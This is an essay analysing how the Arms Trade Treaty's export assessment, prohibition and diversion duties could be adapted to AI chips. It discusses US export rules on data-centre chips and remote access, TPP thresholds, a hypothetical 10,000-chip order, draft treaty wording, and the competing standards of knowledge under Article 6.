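# Applying the Arms Trade Treaty's export assessment and diversion duties to AI chips

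## What the Arms Trade Treaty requires and why AI chips are a hard case

The Arms Trade Treaty is a binding international agreement that regulates the trade in conventional arms, from battle tanks and warships to rifles, without banning any weapon. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013, and it entered into force on 24 December 2014. By August 2026, 118 states had joined, according to a European Union count reported in *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Before arms leave its territory, a member state must refuse certain exports, assess the risks of the others, and take steps against diversion, which roughly means arms reaching an unauthorised user or being put to an unauthorised use.

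The Arms Trade Treaty does not cover AI chips, the processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run large AI models. Several governments, above all the United States, restrict exports of these chips, but each does so under its own law. Treaty duties like those that now govern rifles would be new for chips, and their drafters had weapons in mind. Some of the duties may make little sense for a product that is used mostly for harmless work and whose future uses nobody can list.

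### Origins and purposes

A group of Nobel Peace laureates proposed the treaty, with support from civil society organisations. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* recounts that they objected to the unrestricted spread of weapons after the Cold War and to its part in conflict, poverty and human rights abuses. The "Million Faces" petition of 2006 helped start talks at the United Nations. In 2009 the General Assembly set a timetable, and in 2012 a four-week conference produced a draft, which the United States, Russia and a few other states blocked. A final conference in March 2013 also needed consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria withheld it. Supporters then took the draft to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and it passed by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The most populous abstainers were China, India, Indonesia, Russia and Egypt (Lustgarten 2015,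 *The Arms Trade Treaty*). The text is a compromise, and it doesn't define some terms that a decision may depend on, including "diversion" and "overriding risk".

Under Article 1 of the *Arms Trade Treaty*, as printed by the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office (2015), the treaty aims to establish the highest possible common standards for the international arms trade, and to eradicate the illicit trade and prevent diversion. These aims are meant to serve peace, security and stability, reduce human suffering, and promote cooperation, transparency and responsible action among states.

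The treaty's language on human suffering sets it apart from other export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, is a voluntary body of 42 states that keeps common lists of arms and of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). Its members decide on grounds of national security, and according to the Stimson Center they do not consider possible human rights violations. The treaty's preamble also states that arms regulation "should not hamper" legitimate trade in equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. This clause has little bearing on trade in tanks and missiles, but it would cover most trade in chips.

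### The order of the tests

An official who receives an application applies the treaty's provisions in a set order. Suppose another country's police force wants to buy 5,000 rifles. The official first checks whether the treaty covers the goods. Small arms are one of the eight categories of arms listed in Article 2, so the official moves on to Article 6.

Article 6 prohibits a state from authorising a transfer in three cases. The first is when the transfer would breach UN Security Council measures, in particular an arms embargo. The second is when it would breach the state's relevant obligations under another international agreement. The third is when the state knows, at the time of authorisation, that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. No benefit can outweigh a prohibition once it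 applies, so the official does not go on to assess other factors, such as how well the buyer's police are trained.

Most sales are not barred in this way, so Lustgarten expects Article 7, on export assessment, to be the provision that applies most often in practice. It requires the exporting state to assess, objectively and without discrimination, the potential that the rifles would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. The state must also assess whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) or human rights law, or an offence under the treaties on terrorism and transnational organised crime that the exporting state has joined. Article 7(4) adds the risk of serious gender-based violence and of serious violence against women and children. The official would want to know how the force has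 treated demonstrators and prisoners, and would consider any information the importing state supplies about the end user.

The official must then consider whether any measures could reduce the risks. The treaty's examples are confidence-building measures and programmes that the two states develop together. For a police force, such a programme might provide training in the lawful use of firearms. If the state finds an "overriding risk" of any of the listed harms after considering the available measures, Article 7(3) forbids the export.

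The rifles could still end up with a militia or a dealer. Article 11 requires the exporting state to assess that risk and to consider measures against it, such as examining the parties to the sale or asking for certificates and assurances. The official has to do this before approving the export, because refusal is one of the measures the article lists.

These duties differ in strength. A state "shall not" authorise a prohibited export and "shall" assess the others, but it is only "encouraged" to reassess an authorisation if it learns something new after granting it. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024) describes how governments read such terms. It is non-binding, and the parties endorsed it at their conference in August 2024.

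### What an AI chip is and who uses it

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. A large AI model is essentially a file of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs are good, and running the model passes a user's input through them. Both tasks consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and no longer the newest of its line, draws up to 700 watts. Operators usually mount eight to a server and link the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers and can draw about seven megawatts, excluding cooling.

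Many people who use such chips do not own them. A data centre operator, often a cloud company, buys thousands of chips and rents them out by the hour or under longer contracts. The customer sends data and a program over the network and gets back results or a trained model. Several firms may also share the operator's role. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency of the US Commerce Department, different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the chips, secure the software and use the computing power.

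The same AI chip can help a hospital search scans for tumours, a search engine rank pages, or a weapons laboratory compare warhead designs. In each case it multiplies tables of numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology" in a rule on data centres that mentions better access to health care, education and food. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the risks: more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. The data-centre rule's new licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shop or a social network shows its users. These systems can run on the same chips as weapons design, so the Bureau had to distinguish between uses.

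### Where a chip differs from a rifle

An official who licenses rifles knows that the harm to assess is a shooting. The official doesn't know who would shoot, at whom or in what circumstances, but the buyer's past conduct is decent evidence about that. With chips, the kind of harm is also uncertain, because they will work for years and much of what they will run does not exist when the official signs the licence. Under Article 7, officials must assess what the goods "could be used to" do, and a general-purpose processor could be used to do almost anything. An official who took those words literally would find a risk in every order for chips, while one who insisted on a specific, foreseeable crime would find a risk in hardly any.

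Rifles have civilian uses too, and the treaty's preamble mentions sport and recreation, so chips differ from rifles in degree, though the difference is large. Writers on cyber weapons face the same problem, since many such tools are weapons only when used in a particular way. The Stimson Center reports that some of these writers would regulate behaviour and outcomes instead of technologies. Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty already do something similar, since they list crimes and violations, while Article 2 lists objects. That is a reason to think at least part of the treaty could work for chips.

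A person must hold a rifle to fire it, so the paperwork of the arms trade can follow the weapon to a named end user at a known address. An AI chip can be used remotely by an unknown person on another continent, around the clock, while it stays in the approved building and still belongs to the company on the licence. The US government based its latest controls on this problem. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI), cloud computing has made it increasingly possible to reach advanced American computing power through data centres outside the restricted countries. The arms trade has no ready term for this kind of access. Lustgarten takes the ordinary meaning of diversion to be that the first buyer does not keep permanent possession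 and the item passes to a third party. A data centre that rents out computing power keeps possession of its chips, so the rental does not fit that meaning.

Although remote use makes it harder for the exporting state to see who is using the chips, it also makes it easier for the cloud company operating them to stop a user. No manufacturer can stop a rifle from firing once the buyer has it, but a cloud company can close an account in an afternoon, and its billing records show what each account used.

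AI chips also lead to harm less directly than rifles do. A developer can use a chip to train a model, which is a file that somebody may later use to write malicious code or help design a weapon. Anyone who has the file can copy it easily and run it on other chips, which the exporting state may never have licensed. Seizing the original chips would not remove those copies. Before the harm occurs, the model has to be trained, released or stolen, and then used, and the company that bought the chips may know nothing about any of these steps.

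The United States also tried to control model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control. The government never enforced that rule, and it removed the category for weights in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

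An official also cannot tell how powerful a model is from the number of chips used to develop it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers keep getting more out of the same hardware. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that developed a strong model for far less money than its American competitors spent and released the weights for anyone to download. But Chatham House accepts that export controls restrict the computing power of Chinese companies. A copied model also still needs chips to run, and a great many to do much work. If someone runs a model on the exported chips to carry out a cyberattack, the chain from export to harm is short, and the case looks more like that of the rifle.

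### The law in force and earlier proposals

National law, chiefly that of the United States, currently governs AI chip exports. US controls on advanced computing chips began on 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Chatham House, the administration later relaxed the controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while putting a 25 per cent tariff on them.

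In November 2026 the Bureau tightened the controls again. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. As Morrison Foerster explain, it can bind whoever holds the chips when a data centre later takes on such customers, even if that holder had no part in the original sale.

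A government can rewrite its own export rules whenever its policy changes, as has happened in the last few years, but under a treaty modelled on the Arms Trade Treaty it would owe duties to the other parties. The Bureau also justifies these rules by the national security and foreign policy of the United States, while Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty require a state to consider the people abroad whom its exports might harm. No treaty imposes such duties on the export of AI chips, so any wording that adapts the treaty's tests to chips is a proposal.

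The Stimson Center has already drawn on the Arms Trade Treaty for lessons about offensive cyber tools. It found the treaty's risk assessment instructive, but warned that arms control agreements cannot be applied wholesale to the cyber domain. For semiconductors, the technology lawyer Brunel called for a binding agreement among the United States, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, in *A Proposal for a Semiconductor Export Control Treaty* (2023) and again in C4ISRNET's *Adopt a treaty for semiconductor export control* (2024). Each member would have a veto over the others' exports. Brunel started from the Wassenaar Arrangement and aimed to keep advanced chips from named rivals.

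### An invented order for 10,000 chips

A hypothetical case makes the tests easier to judge. A cloud company in a third country orders 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips. It expects 60% of the capacity to go to local firms and universities. Another 25% is for an AI developer whose parent company is in a restricted state, meaning one to which the exporting state restricts direct sales of such chips. The remaining 15% is for resellers, who buy computing time in bulk and sell it to customers unknown to the cloud company.

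The shares come to 6,000, 2,500 and 1,500 chips, but these numbers don't refer to particular chips. Customers rent capacity, and the operator's software may assign the same chip to a university in the morning and to the developer at night, so an official could not block the 2,500 doubtful chips and approve the rest. The percentages are also forecasts. If the universities need less capacity than the company hopes, nothing in the order itself prevents the company from renting the difference to the developer.

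The American rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is essentially a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The developer's quarter of the order comes to nearly 40 million units, more than three times the threshold, and would need a licence if the restricted state were one of those the rule covers. The resellers' share comes to nearly 24 million. Whether any of that counts depends on where the resellers' customers and their parent companies are headquartered, and the cloud company cannot give the official that information.

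## Which chips and which dealings the duties would cover

### Why chips fall outside the treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty's duties apply only to listed goods. In the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed, Article 2(1) lists eight categories. Three are for land warfare (tanks, other armoured fighting vehicles and large-calibre artillery), two are for combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and one is for warships. The last two are missiles with their launchers, and small arms together with light weapons. Processors are not on the list, so even if engineers used AI chips to train a model that flies a combat aircraft, the treaty would cover only the aircraft.

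Article 3 adds the ammunition that the listed weapons fire, launch or deliver, so it does not cover chips. Article 4 covers parts and components, but only where the export "provides the capability to assemble" a listed weapon, as a crate holding all the parts of a rifle would. Modern missiles contain processors, but a crate of processors does not meet this condition because the buyer would still need the airframe, the motor and the warhead. The treaty does cover a chip exported inside a finished missile, but data-centre chips are not exported in missiles.

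Stretching Article 4, on parts, to cover chips would bring in only some of the duties. Articles 6 and 7 apply to ammunition and parts as well as weapons, but Article 11 on diversion and Article 12 on record-keeping mention only the weapons in Article 2(1). Since governments worry a great deal about chip diversion, a drafter would have to add chips to the list in Article 2(1).

Article 5 requires each party to keep a national control list and send it to the treaty's secretariat, which makes it available to the other parties. A state may list more than the treaty requires, so it could add AI chips. But that entry would have force only under the state's own law, because Article 5(3) encourages wider coverage only of "conventional arms", and a chip is not a conventional arm in any ordinary sense. For the treaty's first seven categories of arms, national definitions must cover at least what the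 UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary reporting scheme, described when the treaty entered into force in 2014. Later additions to the Register do not raise that minimum.

The parties briefly discussed new technologies in March 2026. According to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), written for their twelfth conference, some delegations raised dual-use goods, the blurring of civilian and military applications, and artificial intelligence. Others warned against dwelling on these while small arms and parts remained the priority for many states. Many parties have not yet adopted a comprehensive control list. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo were still drafting theirs and found it hard to match their national categories to those in Article 2(1). A British member of the expert group on the UN Register told the meeting that smaller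 and unmanned vessels with advanced capabilities still fall outside the Register's warship category, and that the group had reached no concrete outcome. Since experts have not yet agreed on how to treat unmanned vessels, the parties are unlikely to bring chips under the treaty by reinterpreting it.

Some of the advice at that meeting would suit chips well. Saferworld, a non-governmental organisation that helps governments apply the treaty, recommended adopting an established international list. Several delegations wanted their lists in a legal form that they could update quickly, which would help with chips because new chips come out far more often than new tanks.

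### Listing chips by performance

A list of product names would go out of date with the next release, so the United States lists chips mainly by their total processing performance. The exact formula is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically perform, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts these two steps separately. Manufacturers' datasheets usually count them separately already, so anyone starting from a datasheet leaves the factor out. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Where a chip supports several lengths, the highest score counts.

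Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives practically the same score. The formula multiplies by bit length because a chip can usually process numbers half as long about twice as fast, so its score would otherwise depend on the format. An official must also use the "dense" speed, which assumes that the chip works through every number. Nvidia advertises nearly 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers in one of the tables it multiplies because they are zero.

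Nvidia's published speeds give the following scores for three generations of its chips. The last column shows how many chips it takes to pass 12 million TPP, the threshold in the American rule of November 2026.

| Chip | Announced | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
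| B200 | 2024 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 334 |

A fixed threshold therefore covers more chips as hardware improves. The main American threshold for a single chip has been 4,800 since October 2022, just below the A100's score. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale that month, scores about 5,300. A threshold that once picked out the best data-centre processors starts to cover consumer goods, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's commitment not to hamper peaceful trade. But developers also keep getting better models out of the same hardware, which is a reason to lower the threshold. No formula settles how to weigh these considerations, so somebody has to review the threshold regularly.

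Manufacturers also design chips to fit the rules. The 2022 controls covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had slower links than the H100 but the same speed on 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed condition. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored under 2,400 TPP but had faster memory than the H100. TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

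Governments can also set a threshold for a whole purchase. The abandoned worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 had an exception for small quantities. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a single recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, because such amounts were thought to pose no significant risk to national security. That is about 1,700 H100s. The 2026 threshold is less than half as high, but it applies instead to the computing power that a data centre supplies to certain customers.

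### Renting out chips is not a transfer

Even with better definitions of the goods, the duties would leave out much of the trade in computing power. Article 2(2) defines "transfer" as export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering. The first four involve moving goods across a border, but no goods move when a cloud company in one country rents 2,500 chips to a developer in another.

Brokering comes closest to covering the sale of computing time, because the treaty does not define it. At the March 2026 meeting, Robert Hunter-Perkins of Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, described brokers as intermediaries who arrange potential arms deals in return for some benefit. A reseller of computing time does something similar, but its customer never acquires a chip. Article 10, on brokering, would therefore apply only if the parties first agreed that access to a chip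 counts as a dealing in the chip.

American law had the same gap. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips could not be sent without a licence. For example, a Chinese company could rent H100s in Malaysia even though it could not buy them.

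The treaty also has an exemption that would cause trouble if a drafter copied it for chips. Under Article 2(3), the treaty does not apply when a state moves arms abroad for its own use and keeps ownership of them. An army can send its tanks to a base in an allied country without an export assessment. The exemption makes sense for arms because the army remains the user and its government is responsible for the army's actions.

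A cloud company that ships 10,000 chips to its own data centre abroad also keeps ownership, and could say that renting them out is its own use. If the exemption covered companies, such a firm could equip data centres anywhere without an assessment, and its customers would decide how to use the chips. The exemption could safely cover chips that a state moves for its own ministries, laboratories or armed forces, but it would have to be narrower for companies. A firm might get a simpler procedure for hardware it keeps, provided that it reports where the chips are and that renting out large amounts of computing power counts as a separate transfer.

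### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has begun to close the gap in its own law. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule without the usual prior public comment. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments remain open until 19 January 2027. Its main provision, section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers exports of advanced chips, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. It requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo ("restricted companies"). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran, North Korea and Sudan. The Bureau decides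 applications case by case.

The rule still requires a licence for a dealing in chips, and the rental matters because it is how somebody will use them. Contrary to some press accounts, the rule does not treat remote access itself as an export. This lets the Bureau act without wholly abandoning its opinions of 2009 and 2014.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold of 12 million TPP applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule also covers American chips in foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value, whereas many other US export controls exempt foreign products with little American content.

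If a data centre takes on restricted customers only later, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs the licence. American law can treat this as a transfer because it counts a change of end use as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in their racks. The Arms Trade Treaty has no concept of an in-country transfer.

Data centres that already supplied restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Shipments already under way when the rule took effect can still be completed within 30 days, under certain conditions.

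A separate provision requires a licence for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files certain reports. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to equip a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further licence requirements.

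A treaty could not easily copy the exemption for American companies, because Article 5(1) of the Arms Trade Treaty requires parties to apply it in a "consistent, objective and non-discriminatory manner". A government might argue that its own companies' projects carry less risk because it can supervise those companies more closely, but that would justify lighter treatment for any well-supervised company, wherever its headquarters are.

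### Criticism of the rule

Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects "contestable". A company that rented chips to Chinese customers before November 2026 could cite the two published opinions that cloud computing fell outside the regulations.

The firm also advises the industry to comment on the threshold and on the method of adding up computing power. The Bureau's explanation of the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to access for "companies". If every restricted customer in a building counts towards one total, 800 Chinese start-ups with one H100 each would put the data centre over the limit, although none could train a large model. If each customer counts separately, a developer could stay under the limit by spreading its work over several affiliates, unless the operator adds their computing power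 together.

TPP also doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for one day exceeds the 12 million TPP threshold while using 48,000 chip-hours, but one who rents 700 for a year stays below it while using more than 6 million. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. That many chip-hours would take about five months on 757 H100s, the most that fit under the threshold, so the rule would slow such a project without preventing it.

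Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises questions about the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and the government's capacity to enforce the rule. Enforcement is probably the hardest of these, because a chip exporter has to investigate who owns its customers' customers, and mostly cloud companies and resellers abroad have that information.

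Early figures suggest that the problem was large and that the rule is having an effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The example order would draw roughly one two-hundredth of that. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, though it is too early to tell how much of it would have posed any danger.

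### The example order under the rule

The example order totals about 158 million TPP, and the developer's 25% share is well over the threshold. If the developer's parent is in China and the exporter knows of the plan, the exporter needs a licence for the chips going into that data centre. To avoid the licence requirement, the cloud company would have to cut the developer's share to about 7.5% and make sure the resellers did not bring in other restricted customers.

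It could also split the order, for example by putting 2,500 chips in each of four unlinked data centres and renting the developer 625 chips in each. Each site would then supply the developer with about 9.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. Training one model on all 2,500 rented chips would require links between the sites, which would make the shares count together again. Running a finished model for users needs no such links, because each site can hold its own copy. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move towards training their models at home and running them abroad.

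Whether the exporter needs a licence also depends on the location. In Norway it would need one only because of the developer or other restricted customers. In Malaysia it would need one for the whole order, even if every chip went to local universities, because the cloud company is not American.

### Possible wording

The wording below is a proposal. The item list could read:

> "AI chip" means a processor with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, whether separate or mounted in other equipment. The duties apply to an export if it would bring the buyer's total for the calendar year above 12 million TPP. Companies under common control count as one buyer. The parties shall review both thresholds every year.

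The minimum quantity exempts most university laboratories and people who buy a graphics card, so the list need not distinguish gaming cards from data-centre chips. Counting affiliated companies together makes it harder to split an order, though it will not catch a smuggler who uses shell companies that appear unrelated. The figures should be in an annex that the parties can change by a vote at their yearly conference, because the Arms Trade Treaty allows them to consider amendments only every three years.

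The definition of transfer should count hours as well as speed:

> "Transfer" means the export, import, transit, trans-shipment or brokering of AI chips, and the supply of large-scale remote access to them. Access is large-scale if a supplier provides a customer from another state, directly or through resellers, with more than 26 billion TPP-hours in any twelve months. A customer is from another state if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters outside the state where the data centre is. The supplier shall add up the access it provides from all its data centres, and shall count companies under common control as one customer. A state's movement of chips for its own use is not a transfer while the state owns them and supplies no large-scale remote access to others.

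The figure of 26 billion equals 12 million TPP running continuously for 90 days, or about 1.6 million hours on an H100. The developer in the example order would pass it after 27 days, even if the cloud company had divided its chips among four sites. The local firms and universities would fall outside the definition unless they had foreign parents. For remote access, the state where the data centre is located would have to take on the duties of an exporting state, because the country that sold the chips may have no authority over the rental.

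The definition applies to companies from any country, so it would cover a lot of ordinary business. At two dollars per chip-hour, a foreign customer would reach the limit by spending about $3.3 million a year, which is not much for a bank or a car maker. The parties would have to raise the limit or let states issue general authorisations for groups of low-risk customers.

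## Article 6: when an export must be refused outright

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty lists the transfers that no party may authorise. It covers every kind of transfer, whereas the risk assessment in Article 7 covers only exports. To adapt Article 6 for AI chips, a drafter has to know whether an official deciding on a sale could recognise that it was forbidden.

The prohibitions are absolute. A government could not approve chips for a data centre that would help to carry out a genocide, even if a hospital would use the same building. According to the Voluntary Guide by the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, mitigating measures cannot make the transfer permissible either.

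Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist*, which Lucy Richardson wrote for that coalition of campaign groups, tells officials to consider mitigating measures before they rate the likelihood of a crime under Article 6. This seems to conflict with the position that mitigation cannot excuse a sale under that article, but the two are compatible if a measure counts only as evidence of how likely the crime is. Removing a suspect customer from a deal, for example, may change what the official has reason to expect. If the official still expects the crime, the export must be refused.

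### Embargoes and existing treaties

Article 6(1) bars a transfer that would breach the exporting state's obligations under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the part that lets the Security Council bind every member. These obligations usually come from arms embargoes, but the Voluntary Guide also includes binding economic sanctions on states, people and organisations, if they concern the goods in question. Control Arms adds that embargoes generally forbid indirect supply too, so officials should consider whether the buyer might pass the goods on.

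Article 6(1) needs hardly any change for chips, because an official can look up the UN Security Council's measures. Resolution 2397 of December 2017 already bars states from supplying North Korea with machinery in two chapters of the international customs code that include computers and integrated circuits. The Council is unlikely to restrict chips much further, since China, Russia and the United States can each veto a new measure. In the example order, Article 6(1) would matter only if someone under sanctions owned, or was buying through, one of the resellers.

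Article 6(2) bars a transfer that would breach the exporting state's relevant obligations under other treaties it has joined. Among these treaties, states have cited the UN Charter, the conventions on landmines, cluster munitions, organised crime and corruption, and several human rights treaties. The provision does not cover customary international law, which binds states without a treaty.

The clause is easiest to apply when the other treaty bans the goods themselves. A party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions may not transfer these weapons to anyone, apart from small numbers for training or destruction, so an official who sees them on an application hardly needs to study the buyer. No treaty bans AI chips in this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to help anyone make chemical weapons. That would rule out selling chips to a laboratory that designs nerve agents,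 but the official would first have to find out what the laboratory was doing.

### Knowledge of a crime

Article 6(3) prohibits an export if the state "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The war crimes it covers are grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks on civilians, and any others defined in treaties that the state has joined. Some governments voluntarily apply it to other war crimes too.

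Genocide and crimes against humanity can also take place in peacetime. Imprisonment and persecution count as crimes against humanity if they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. These two acts matter for chip exports because a government is more likely to use a data centre to find and detain people than to kill them.

The treaty does not define "knowledge". When the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation asked governments how they read the term, most described it as reliable facts or information available to the state when it authorises the transfer. Some also included what the state should have known, and concluded that the state must look for information. In a later discussion, several governments argued that only this wider standard, known as constructive knowledge, fits the treaty's purpose, because a state will rarely be certain. Other participants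 held that the treaty requires actual knowledge as a minimum.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, supports a constructive knowledge standard. In its view, a state must refuse an export if it has "substantial grounds to believe" that the recipient would use the weapons for one of the listed crimes. The state must seek out reasonably available information and consider it along with what it already holds. It must then predict how the recipient will behave, partly from past conduct, but it does not need proof of past crimes beyond reasonable doubt.

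Supporters of actual knowledge point to the rules on when one state shares responsibility for another's wrongdoing. According to Control Arms, the drafters of those rules rejected an "ought to have known" standard. The group answers that the rules assign blame after the event, while Article 6 is meant to prevent crimes. It adds that the treaty's negotiators rejected a proposal to ban only transfers made for the purpose of facilitating those crimes. That rejection shows that a state can breach Article 6(3) without wanting the crime to happen, but not that the negotiators accepted constructive knowledge as enough.

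Court rulings give better support. In Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro (2007), the International Court of Justice held that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide if it "was aware, or should normally have been aware" of a serious danger. Whatever Article 6(3) means, the Genocide Convention therefore already judges a state that licenses arms by what it should have known about the danger of genocide. The Red Cross interprets the Geneva Conventions similarly, as requiring states not to transfer weapons if facts or past patterns lead them to expect violations. The choice of standard therefore matters most for crimes against humanity.

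An official also has to decide how likely the crime must be before the export is prohibited. Control Arms reads "would" as more demanding than "could" but less demanding than "will", and compares the threshold to the reasonable suspicion that justifies opening a criminal investigation. Under its checklist, officials consider whether the recipient has both the intent and the capability to commit the crime, then rate the likelihood as low, medium or high. A high rating prohibits the transfer, and a medium one probably does too. Governments that insist on actual knowledge would be unlikely to accept this approach, because it makes Article 6(3) similar to the risk assessment in Article 7.

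The checklist is more persuasive on whose knowledge counts. The treaty binds the state as a whole, so a licensing office cannot claim to be unaware of a UN report that the same government's diplomats have discussed in public. For chips, this would widen the inquiry considerably, since intelligence agencies may know a great deal about a foreign AI developer that they never tell the licensing office.

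### The American definition of knowledge

The United States is not a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, but its export regulations define knowledge (15 CFR 772.1). The definition covers both positive knowledge that something exists or is substantially certain to happen and "awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The authorities can infer such awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, the high-probability standard has been in the regulations since 1996, and American law applies a similar standard to companies that pay bribes through agents.

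This definition falls between actual knowledge and the Red Cross formula. It covers an exporter that ignores obvious warning signs, but may not cover one that carelessly failed to ask a question. The Red Cross formula would count the answer as knowledge if the exporter could reasonably have obtained it. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing "high probability", but "high probability" remains in the regulations.

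The Bureau applied the definition to AI in May 2025. Under BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an exporter may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud company if it knows that the company will use them to train a model for a customer from Macau or an embargoed country such as China, and that somebody will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applies if a data centre puts chips it already has to such a use, or if an American provides support for the training.

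The statement warns companies not to "self-blind", which means avoiding information to escape a licence requirement. Even if foreign companies that train such models have broken no American rule, the Bureau may also put them on its Entity List, which restricts what others may sell them. The policy is narrower than Article 6(3) because it covers training a model but not running a finished one, and it requires a licence where Article 6(3) would require a refusal. It is also wider, because the exporter needs to know only of a type of use, and no crime has to be in prospect.

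The policy apparently still stands. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, a law firm's note on guidance the Bureau of Industry and Security gave on 31 May 2026, advises data centre operators to keep evaluating their obligations under the policy as they take on clients or add capacity. The Bureau did not mention any withdrawal when it announced its rule of November 2026. The policy statement interprets regulations on weapons and military-intelligence uses, and those regulations exist independently of it.

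Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, another law firm's alert, argues that the policy puts cloud companies on notice that customers from these countries may be training such models. The Bureau may therefore be able to impute knowledge to the companies in some cases. Such notice is useful when it names a particular laboratory or ministry. A warning about every customer from China reveals little about any one of them, and if it counted as knowledge, a Chinese bank would be treated the same as a weapons designer.

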